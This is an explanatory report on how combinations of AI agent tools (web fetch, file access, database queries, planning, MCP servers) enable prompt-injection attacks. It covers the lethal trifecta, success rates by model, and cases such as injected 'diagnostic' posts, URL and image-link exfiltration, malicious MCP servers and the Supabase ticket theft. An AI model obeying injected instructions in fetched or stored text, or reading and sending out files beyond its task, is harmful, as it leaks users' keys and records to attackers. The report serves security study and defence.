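# Dangerous combinations of AI agent tools: web fetch, file writing, database queries and planning

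## How an agent connects its tools, and which combinations are dangerous

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses a tool, reads the result, and chooses again until it has something to give the user. A tool is a function the model can call, such as fetching a web page, writing a file or querying a database. A reviewer who inspects one tool alone will usually find nothing wrong with it. Combining tools is dangerous because text that arrives through one can affect what the agent does with another. For example, a web page may contain an instruction to read a private file. If the agent follows it and can also send data over the internet, the file's contents can end up with whoever wrote the page.

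In at least one large study, most of the security flaws found in agents came from combinations of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who fed automatically generated inputs to 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which appeared only when the agent used more than one tool. The share could well differ in commercial products.

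### One harmless request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer. A program called the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

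All the text that the model reads before its next step is its context. Suppose an office manager has an assistant that can plan, query the company database, fetch web pages and write files. The manager asks it to compare what the company pays for printer paper with the prices on a supplier's website, and to save a short report. Before any call, the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of every tool, and the manager's request. Then it grows:

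1. The model calls the planning tool and records its steps: look up the company's prices, read the supplier's page, write the comparison. This plan enters the context as text that the model itself wrote.
2. The model queries the database. Rows come back with past orders, the prices paid and perhaps an account number, so the context now holds private data.
3. The model fetches the supplier's page, and the text of the page enters the context. Its author works for another company, and neither the manager nor the developer has read it.
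4. The model composes the report from everything above and calls the file-writing tool with a file name and the finished text. A short confirmation comes back.
5. The model produces a message for the manager instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

Nothing goes wrong here, and the mixing makes the assistant useful, because it could not write the comparison without reading the supplier's prices next to the company's own. But the file name, the report's wording and any further call the model might make depend on the whole context, including the supplier's page. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model still sees earlier text when it makes later choices, at least until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Each new prompt also includes the model's intermediate reasoning. *An Empirical Study of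 Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same accumulation in ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

### How tools from different makers meet

The manager's assistant would probably get its tools from several suppliers. Agents usually connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs called servers offer tools to agents. The application that runs the model is called the host, and inside it a client manages the connection to each server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a survey of the standard by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), explains that servers can also offer data and ready-made prompt templates.

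*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces one request through the protocol. The host sends the model the user's words and a description of each available tool. The model decides whether it needs a tool and, if so, produces a structured call. The client forwards the call to the right server, which does the work and returns the result to the model. The tool descriptions that guide the model's choice are free text written by the server's maker, and the protocol does not validate them.

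The assistant in the example could be built from common parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists popular MCP servers for reading and writing files, querying PostgreSQL and SQLite databases, searching and scraping the web, and step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Anthropic's directory lists over 950 servers.

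Two servers on the same host have no direct connection, but the model reads text from both in the same context, so text from one can affect how the model uses the other. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather server that cannot query a banking server itself, but whose text can lead the assistant to do so. The paper also notes that MCP's documentation only recommends asking the user's permission before a tool call, and that the protocol does not enforce it. The July 2026 release of MCP tightened authorization, which governs how servers connect to a company's login systems. Authorization does not govern what the model does with one server's text when it calls another.

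The operating system often offers little protection either, because MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little isolation. Li and colleagues scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and file functions in 613. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that limits file and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, whose developers have to provide their own safeguards.

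### Why fetched text can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address.

The analogy is misleading on the point that matters most for defence, as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data. A programmer can send the two separately, in a parameterised query, and the engine will never execute the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whether they came from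 the manager's request or the supplier's page.

Models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, even when the harness labels its text. Codex attaches a role to each message, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Developers also train models to give instructions precedence over text in a document that only looks like an instruction. These measures help. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But models learn how much weight to give the labels, and they can get it wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a 2025 attack that read like a routine office email about a restructuring but included a task for the recipient's assistant. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular request from the user. An attacker may also be able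 to post a thousand pages, and the attack succeeds if just one of them works.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights gets it to act on their behalf. The manager's assistant can be misused this way. The supplier's webmaster has no account on the company's database, but the assistant does, and a query prompted by the supplier's page looks exactly like one made for the manager. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody knows how to remove the confusion. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as direct access to the tools would allow.

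That worst case grows with each tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that whoever manipulates the agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools. (Its entry for "confused deputy" is narrower and covers servers that pass a user's login consent to the wrong party.) Often nobody has deliberately granted all these permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent also inherits authority from the environment it runs in, so an assistant started from a developer's terminal may be able to read whatever the developer can.

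### Sources, sinks and tool chains

Security engineers describe such attacks as flows from a source, where untrusted or private data enters, to a sink, an operation that can do harm with that data. Lecture slides from UT Austin list emails, pull requests (proposed changes to a code project), web pages and software dependencies among the untrusted sources. They list the command line, files, the network and cloud services among the sinks. In the printer-paper example, the supplier's page is an untrusted source, the database is a private source, and the file-writing tool is a sink.

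A tool chain is a sequence of tool calls in which a later call depends on the output or side effect of an earlier one, and the side effects are easy to overlook. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a tool that checks configuration files and another that posts notifications to a team's web address. The checker, which has no network access, reads a file of passwords and leaves its report in a temporary folder. The notifier then picks up the report and sends it, although it has no permission to open the password file itself. The passwords leave the machine even though neither tool's code calls the other and neither tool breaks its own rules. Besides files, Shah and Kathrotia list settings in the running process and the agent's conversation memory as links between tools. A link through a file can also take effect after a delay. For example,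 an agent may alter a test file that does its damage when an automated build runs later.

*CompoSkill* (2026) divides tool chains into a source, a bridge and a terminal. In its main example, these are a configuration reader, a formatting tool and an email sender. The formatting tool turns database credentials into a tidy audit report that still contains them. The injected text in this case named no tools. It was worded like a compliance notice and asked for a report to be sent to an outside audit team, and the agent worked out which tools to use.

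Some tool combinations break a rule even without an attacker. Schneider and colleagues describe a database tool that is cleared to handle confidential records and a planning tool that is cleared only for less sensitive internal material. If the agent puts query results into its plan, the planning tool processes data it isn't cleared for, even though nothing leaves the organisation. Whether that counts as harm depends on the organisation's policy. Most documented problems involve an outsider.

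### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known rule of thumb for spotting a dangerous set of tools. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The third lets the agent move private data to a place the attacker can read, which security writers call exfiltration.

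Models at least sometimes follow instructions in whatever text reaches them. Untrusted content lets an attacker supply the instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and outside communication provides a way to send it out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads hostile pages and private files but can't send anything can be fooled without leaking data. The rule depends only on the agent's capabilities, so a user can apply it without knowing how any particular attack works. It also applies to better-trained models. Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three, which may be too strong for the products of late 2026, but the rule still holds if attacks succeed only occasionally.

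The hard part is stopping data from leaving. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can leak data, whether it calls a service, loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. His list of exploits against commercial products has 17 entries from April 2023 to June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. People who combine MCP servers on their own have no vendor to do this for them. Even a single server can meet all the conditions for an attack. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code repositories and publish changes.

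The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent with no access to secrets and no way to send messages can still overwrite a file or run a harmful program, so later guidelines such as the Rule of Two also cover changes to files and systems.

### A catalogue of dangerous pairings

The table shows the main pairings as data flows. Two of the outcomes are content injection, which means planting attacker-chosen text in a file, record or page that an agent or a person will later trust, and supply-chain poisoning, which means altering software, packages or build systems so that the harm reaches everyone who uses them.

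| Pairing | What the first tool supplies | What the second does with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch and file reading | Text from a stranger's page that directs the agent to a private file | Copies the file's contents into the context | Theft of the file, once any channel carries the contents out |
| Database query and a channel the attacker can read | Private rows, sometimes next to an instruction that the attacker stored in a record | Puts the rows into a message, a support ticket, a shared table or a web address | Exfiltration of records |
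| Web fetch and file writing | Text that the attacker wants to outlast the visit | Saves it in notes, memory or a settings file | Content injection that affects later sessions |
| File writing and command execution | A script, test or configuration file with attacker-chosen content | Runs the file, or runs a program that loads it | The attacker's code runs with the user's permissions |
| Untrusted text and package or build tools | A suggestion in a bug report, a project's documentation or a web page | Installs, builds or publishes software accordingly | Supply-chain poisoning |
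| Web fetch and planning | A false statement about the task or its progress | Revises the list of steps and picks the next one | The agent's other tools work towards the attacker's goal |

A planner is the part of an agent, or the one agent among several, that breaks a task into steps and picks the next. Unlike the other tools, it need not touch anything outside the conversation. Codex's planning tool, for instance, only updates a list of steps. The harm happens in whichever tool the agent calls next, so combining a planner with other tools is as dangerous as the most powerful tool it can direct. A hostile web page has less room to influence a plan that the agent finalizes before reading any outside text than one it rewrites after every fetch.

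The pairings also overlap because one tool can play two roles, and web fetching is the clearest case. A fetch brings text in, but it also sends out the address it requests, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that "a URL can carry more than a destination". If an injected instruction gets the model to load an address containing a customer's name, the site's owner receives that name, possibly through a background request that the user never notices. An agent with a fetch tool and any private data therefore has the whole trifecta.

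Vendors have narrowed this exit in different ways. OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to user conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. For other addresses, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for Claude's fetch function, says the model may not construct its own addresses, but still warns developers against combining the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data. Willison (2026) reports that the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude without any constructed address. The tool could follow links inside pages it had fetched, so Claude could reveal the data to the site's owner through the links it chose. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

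Databases and files also have two roles. A customer table is a private source, but it is also an untrusted source if customers can enter text in it. A file is a sink when the agent writes to it, and it becomes a source if the agent reads it later.

*MCP-38* classifies these combinations differently, listing four types of chain under "parasitic toolchains". Its read-exfil chain, a file reader followed by a web client, is the core of the file-theft pairing in the table, and its database-email chain is one form of the database pairing. Its command execution chain is a series of command-line calls that each look harmless, and it need not involve a written file. Its data transformation chain encodes, compresses or splits data so that monitoring software will miss it. It has no row in the table because it is a middle step, much like the bridge in *CompoSkill*, and could be part of any of the thefts.

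Those four types don't include persistent files, build tools or planning. Shen and colleagues sort threats by the kind of remedy they need, so some related material appears under other headings. For example, gradual manipulation of an agent's plan has its own entry. The supply chain entry deals mainly with malicious MCP servers in public registries, which is a different problem from a legitimate build tool acting on untrusted text.

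By contrast, only two of the eight hazards Shah and Kathrotia list for coding agents concern leaked secrets. The other six involve altering or running something, and two of those involve databases. In one, a clean-up tool overwrites the files that define a production database. In the other, a database client runs a prepared change that grants extra privileges. A database connection that can write is therefore itself a sink. Shah and Kathrotia list planning as a trigger rather than a hazard. A planning agent splits a goal into harmless-looking subtasks, and a second agent carries them out, when a single agent might have refused the whole job.

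## Web fetch, file reading and sending: theft of private files

An agent that can search the web, read files and send email can leak a document that nobody asked it to open. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) described such a theft step by step, counted the publicly available tools that could be used in one, and tried it on real applications.

### From a social media post to a stolen configuration file

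In their example, a user has connected three ordinary MCP servers to an assistant: one searches a social media platform, one reads files on the computer and one sends email. The user asks for the latest posts about a security conference, and the results include an attacker's post that mentions the conference. The post also contains instructions for any AI assistant processing it to carry out a "routine diagnostic" by reading a certain configuration file and emailing its contents to an address for a security audit. The model treats these instructions as part of its task. It opens the file, which holds API keys (secret codes that give a program access to paid or private services), and emails the contents to the address. The user still gets the posts they asked for, and if the application makes tool calls without asking permission, they have no reason to suspect anything.

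Zhao and colleagues divide the attack into three phases. In "parasitic ingestion", a tool brings the attacker's text into the context. In "privacy collection", the model uses another tool to read private data. In "privacy disclosure", it sends that data out. The phases correspond to the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

The attacker needs only an inbox and a place to post text that the agent will later read. They don't break into the application, the model or any server. They also don't have to know which tools the victim has installed, because the model finds the ones it needs. They can guess that the targeted file exists, because an application that uses MCP servers has to keep its list of them somewhere.

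The paper gives two root causes. The first is a lack of "context-tool isolation", meaning that nothing prevents the text one tool brings in from influencing the model's choice of the next tool call. The second is that MCP does not enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. A search for conference posts requires neither file access nor email, but the assistant had both throughout.

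Zhao and colleagues blame these gaps in the protocol and say that language models are not inherently unsafe. Their experiments support this only in part, since some models refused the attack while using the same protocol and tools. The two gaps seem to leave the model as the only safeguard whenever the user isn't checking each call.

### How common the necessary tools are

To count the tools that could be used in such an attack, the researchers built a scanner called MCP-SEC. They collected 1,360 servers, offering 12,230 tools, from two online directories and a public list. A language model read each tool's description and judged whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send text out. Three reviewers checked its answers, and this stage flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then had the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, use the flagged tools. They planted fake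 secrets where they could and searched the logs for them. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers (27.2%).

The 8.7% figure includes tools that work as intended, so it is not the share of faulty tools. A web fetcher, for example, counts as "exploitable" simply because it fetches text from the web. The test prompts also named the tool to be used, so they showed what each tool can do but not whether an attacker could get a model to use it.

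In another respect, the figure is probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers had trouble getting, for example because the provider wanted a credit card or a company login. Others needed complicated setups or didn't run reliably. The researchers couldn't confirm tools that never ran, which may explain much of the drop from 5,666 to 1,062.

Most of the confirmed tools can do just one of the three jobs:

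| Capability | Tools that have it | Tools that have only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 472 |
| Read private data | 406 | 391 |
| Send text out | 190 | 180 |

Seventeen tools have two of the three capabilities, and only two tools have all three. One of these runs commands on the user's computer. Commands can download a page, open a file and upload it, so this tool alone is enough for the theft.

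With the other 1,060 tools, an attacker has to get the agent to combine at least two, and usually three. This isn't much of an obstacle, because people install servers so that the agent can combine them. Zhao and colleagues found tools that bring in outside text on 28% of social media servers, tools that read private data on 29% of servers for software development and testing, and tools that send text out on 37% of communication and email servers. Someone who installs one popular server from each group may well have everything the attack requires. Many of these servers have few users, but 82 of the 370 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

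### Ten chains and a hundred attempts

The researchers next assembled ten tool chains, mostly from popular servers, and attacked each one ten times. For nine chains, they randomly paired tools from different servers, and the tenth used only tools from one Microsoft 365 server. For most chains, they put the malicious instruction on a web page and, playing the victim, asked Cursor to fetch it. Cursor chose the model automatically, which is its default setting, and ran without asking for approval. They counted an attempt as a success if the private data went to the intended recipient.

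| Where the instruction came in | What the agent read | Where it sent the data | Successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | A local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| Web page opened in an automated browser | Settings of a desktop-control tool | Notion page | 7 |
| Web request | Excel sheet | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web fetch | Slack channel history | Campaign in the Instantly mailing service | 4 |
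| Gmail message | Log of recent tool calls | New issue in a tracker | 3 |
| Microsoft 365 email | Other emails in the mailbox | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
| Web fetch | Environment variables (settings that often include keys) | Slack message | 2 |
| Web scraper | Projects in Linear, a work tracker | New item in monday.com, another work tracker | 2 |
| Web page visit | SQL database | New issue in Linear | 1 |
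| Web scraper | Board items in monday.com | Folder in Discogs, a music catalogue | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that nine of ten chains worked, but the successes in the table add up to 36 in 100 attempts. The figures differ because the researchers counted a chain as working if it leaked data at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A chain that works 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of being counted as working after ten attempts, and one that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance.

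The success rate per attempt matters most to someone deciding whether to let an agent read one doubtful page. But an attacker can leave the page up for everyone's agents to find, so an attack that works one time in ten is still useful to them.

The attacker's text reached the model's context in every run, so the 64 failures happened later, when the model had to choose and use the other tools. Zhao and colleagues think the model does this more readily when the tools are related. Reading a file and emailing it is normal office work, but publishing a work plan as the name of a music folder is not. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table. It fits the middle less well, where copying projects from one work tracker to another worked only twice. With ten attempts per chain, the difference between six successes and eight could easily be chance.

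The Microsoft 365 chain needed only one server. A hostile email led the agent to list the user's earlier messages and send them to the attacker. Full access to a single mailbox gives an assistant the whole trifecta, because it can read private messages, receive untrusted ones and send mail out.

A person who reviews each tool call could stop the theft, but the experiments left out this safeguard. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones also let the agent run without approvals.

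### Which models followed the instruction

In a further experiment, the researchers took the most successful chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) and tried it with different models in five applications. They worded the instruction in three ways: forcefully, politely, and in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits that people can't read without a decoder. Each combination got five attempts. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

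| Model | Leaks | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 | 0% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of application, except with GPT-4.1. Nine of its 12 leaks happened in Codex, and it leaked nothing in two of the other applications, so the program around the model, with its own instructions and tool descriptions, can apparently make some difference. The Base64 version worked less often than the plain ones against the two weakest models, but still succeeded in about half of the attempts.

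The two perfect scores are good news, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the 75 attempts were independent, a model that leaks 4% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of leaking nothing. More importantly, the researchers used three fixed wordings and did not adapt them to the model. Anthropic tested the same Claude model as a browser agent against an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time without additional safeguards and 1.9% of the time with the best safeguards Anthropic had at the time.

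### How well newer models resist

All the models in that comparison are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models are much harder to trick, at least in the tests that developers publish.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of Opus 4.5, which is of the same generation as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The security company Gray Swan attacked it with very strong injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Attacks on some competing models succeeded as much as 92% of the time. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time. The 63% figure suggests that the model was weak in some situations and solid in others, and that attackers who failed often kept failing.

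Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did far better on a newer Gray Swan test. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic developed the test with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work on a range of models, and it replaces a benchmark on which Claude models already scored close to the maximum. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the largest gains in agent safety between the two models were in resisting injections.

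In web browsing, where an agent meets the most text from strangers, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Safeguards outside the model can account for a large part of a result like this. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of browser attempts when the model worked alone and in 0.5% with safeguards on. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in any of the 129 environments either. A company that builds its own agent on the bare model may not get the same protection.

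OpenAI's results are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 covered only attacks it already knew, and only against connectors, the tools that link ChatGPT to other services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 when the attack arrives directly in the chat and higher rates when it arrives through tools and outside content. The attack in Zhao and colleagues' example of theft arrives the second way.

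*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that two figures that look alike may measure different things. The paper compared nine benchmarks along nine dimensions, including whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack waits for some condition, and whether the text concerns the same topic as the user's request. Most benchmarks covered only a small part of the possibilities, and 13% of the pairwise combinations of attack properties had no test case in any of the nine. Anthropic's own figures are also hard to compare. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is much higher than the 8.0% that Anthropic had reported for the older Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards. Since the newer model did better on other tests, the most likely explanation is that the test had become harder.

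These scores are also for models that already have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. Given recent progress, newer models probably resist simple attacks like the fake diagnostic nearly always. Even rare failures matter, though, because many agents can read the same public web page. If 10,000 agents with the right tools read a hostile page and 0.2% of them follow its instructions, the attacker steals files from 20 users. Cheaper or older models, which many people still run, may do considerably worse.

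### When the fetch tool is also the way out

In all ten chains above, the data left through a tool made for sending or publishing. But a web fetch can also carry data out in the address it requests. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters in practice in eight widely used coding agents. They withheld the agents' names while the vendors dealt with the findings.

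One of the eight, which they call A4, fetched web pages without asking the user. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The agent reads a page, or some other outside text, that contains the attacker's instruction.
2. Following the instruction, it opens a private file. A4 and two of the other agents could read files outside the user's project folder without approval.
3. It puts the contents of the file into a web address on the attacker's server.
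4. It fetches that address, and the attacker has the data.

Two tools that nominally only read are enough to steal private files. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to open a file, because A4's context contains information about the user's system and the contents of files open in the editor from the start.

So Zhao and colleagues probably undercounted the tools that can send text out. They classed only six tools as able both to bring in outside text and to send text out, but any fetch tool that accepts an arbitrary address can do both. Some of their 487 tools for outside text can't, because they only search a particular service, but the number of tools that can send text out is likely to be well above 190.

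Another agent in the study, A2, could leak data without a tool call at the final step. It had a built-in feature for drawing diagrams, which could include images from the web. Lee and colleagues planted an instruction in an issue (a public bug report or request on a code project). The agent then read a key from a settings file in the user's home folder and wrote a diagram containing an image address with the key inside it. When the program displayed the diagram, it requested the image, which sent the key to the server at that address. The request didn't go through an approval step because displaying an answer doesn't count as using a tool. The vendor has since fixed the flaw.

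Requiring approval before each fetch helps only if it applies to every tool that can reach the web. A1, an agent that runs in the code editor VS Code, required permission for its own fetch tool. But extensions could set whether their own tools required permission, and a web search extension from Microsoft didn't require it. Neither did six others among the ten most-installed extensions that offer tools to agents. Limiting file access to the project folder can also fail, because most of the agents mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside the project can lead to a private file outside it.

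The researchers were able to steal files from anywhere on the computer with four of the eight agents, without the user's approval. Some vendors replied that certain behaviours were intended and would not be changed. Their security rules generally exclude attacks that the user sets off, and here the user sends the agent to the hostile page. Lee and colleagues answer that searching the web and downloading a project are ordinary uses of a coding agent. This seems right, since a user who inspected each page before the agent read it would be doing the agent's work.

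An attacker can also have the agent make private files available online instead of sending them. Chang and colleagues describe a web page that tells a coding agent to serve its project files from the user's own computer, make them reachable from the internet and send out the address, so the outgoing message contains only a link. In a variant, the attacker splits the instructions between two pages, and a filter that checks each page separately may not flag either.

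Sometimes an agent leaks private data by posting it on a public website. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. In the attack, someone files an issue containing planted instructions on a public project, and the owner asks an agent to look through the open issues. The agent follows the instructions, reads the owner's private projects, and publishes what it finds in a proposed change to the public project.

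### When the attacker supplies the server

The attacks so far have used only legitimate tools. In *Trivial Trojans*, the weather server is malicious from the start, and the attack needs only one legitimate tool, a server connected to the user's bank. The attacker supplies both the instruction and a way to send the data out, so the attack doesn't depend on the victim also having an email tool or an unguarded web fetch tool.

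Building this server took little skill. The authors started with a weather example from MCP's official documentation and added fewer than 25 lines of code. The new parts were a set of instructions for "personalized" forecasts and a tool that sends data to a free web address. Under the instructions, the assistant should look up the user's bank balance to give advice that suits their budget, such as whether to take a taxi or public transport in the rain, and then send the balance off to help "improve" the service. The whole set-up took less than two hours. One author tried it with Claude Desktop and his own bank account, and the web address received his balance, his location and the time.

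Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of attack less realistic than theirs, because it depends on the victim installing an unverified server. The attacker does have to persuade each victim separately, whereas one hostile post can reach many people's agents. But *Trivial Trojans* notes that MCP servers spread through GitHub and community directories without any security vetting, and a weather service is easy to install without much thought. A malicious server can also be more dependable than a web page, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to come across it. Lee and colleagues found that in all eight coding agents, a server's tool descriptions enter the context without any further action by the user.

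The demonstration was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. Access to the bank also expires after 30 hours unless the user logs in again. Claude Desktop asked for permission before every tool call, including the one that sent out the balance, and the author, who knew about the attack, approved them all. The paper assumes that ordinary users would do the same because each request seems to fit the weather advice. That is plausible for the balance lookup, but a careful user might well wonder why a weather service would send data to an unfamiliar address.

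## Database queries and a table the attacker can read: the Supabase case

In most of the thefts described so far, the data left by email, through a web request or in a post on another service. In 2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a theft that needed only a database connection. The agent read the attacker's instruction in one of the database's tables and copied secrets into that same table, where the attacker could read them.

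The database ran on Supabase, a service that hosts Postgres databases for apps. In April 2025 Supabase released an MCP server that lets coding agents query and change these databases directly. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases.

### From a support ticket to leaked keys

The demonstration used an ordinary support system. Customers write in through a public form, support staff answer them, and a developer maintains the database with the help of Cursor. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by a security vendor, lists the permissions of each:

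| Who | Database role | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | Anonymous | Creating a ticket and adding messages to it |
| Support worker | Support | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Service | Running any database command on any table |

Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the attack, which goes as follows:

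1. The attacker files a ticket. Part of its text addresses the coding agent. It asks the agent to read a private table of integration tokens (keys for connecting to other services) and to add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The database stores the ticket next to everyone else's. Nothing happens yet.
3. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent queries the table, and the attacker's text enters the context.
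4. The agent takes the text for part of its job and reads the token table, as the service role allows.
5. The agent adds a row containing the tokens to the table of support messages, which the service role also allows.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the new message.

The developer made one harmless request and never mentioned the tokens, and the support worker played no part. If the agent had used the support worker's role, the database would have refused the query in step 4.

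### Why row-level security did not help

Row-level security is a Postgres feature that lets a developer set rules for which rows of a table each role may read or change. Customers, for example, can then see only their own tickets. Supabase apps rely heavily on row-level security, and the app in the demonstration had it switched on.

But Postgres applies the rules to the role that sends a query, regardless of whose words led to it. The attacker's role could not read the token table, so the developer's agent read it for them, using a role that is exempt from the rules by design. Pomerium notes that nobody violated any database permission, and calls this a classic case of the confused deputy.

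Supabase objected to the claim that its server "bypasses" row-level security. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) maintains that the rules stay fully enforced and that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate. The rules worked for every role they covered, but they didn't cover the agent's role. In the last step of the attack, they helped the attacker by letting customers read their own tickets.

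### A shared table as the way out

The agent wrote the stolen tokens to the database as a support message, using the connection it needs for its work. The attacker then collected them through the company's own website. Network isolation, which blocks an agent's outbound traffic, would not have stopped this theft, because the agent didn't fetch a web address, send an email or contact any of the attacker's servers.

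An agent can therefore leak data without a network tool if it can write to a table that an attacker can read. The same is true of any other place where the agent can write and an outsider can read, such as a product description or a public profile. To close this route, a company has to know who can read each table its agents can change, which takes more work than listing the agents' network tools.

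Willison points out that most attacks of this kind rely on users combining several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server, like GitHub's before it, could supply the whole lethal trifecta alone. Zhao and colleagues found very few single tools that could do this, but whether a general database tool can do it depends on the database it is connected to. The same tool is far less dangerous when only employees can read and write the table, and a survey of tools can't show which tables people will connect.

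### Stored text as an entry point

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that an agent will visit it. With a database, the attacker can submit the instructions through the company's own form, in any field that outsiders can fill in, such as a name, a delivery note or a review. Weeks may pass before an agent reads the record, and every agent that reads it later is exposed too.

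Security writers call this stored prompt injection. Developers can easily overlook it because the text comes from the company's own records. A developer who would hesitate to let an agent with full database access read a stranger's website may let it read the tickets table without considering the risk.

One precaution is to screen messages before any agent with powerful tools sees them. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes how an ordinary programming mistake can defeat this check. A SQLite server that Anthropic had published as an example for developers inserted users' text directly into database commands, which made it vulnerable to SQL injection.

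In Trend Micro's example, new tickets stay "pending" until a filter has checked them for malicious prompts, and an AI agent then handles those marked "open". The attacker fills in the ticket form with text that ends the intended database command early and adds another. The second command creates a ticket that is already "open" and contains an instruction for the agent, so the filter never examines it. When the agent reaches this ticket, it follows the instruction and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

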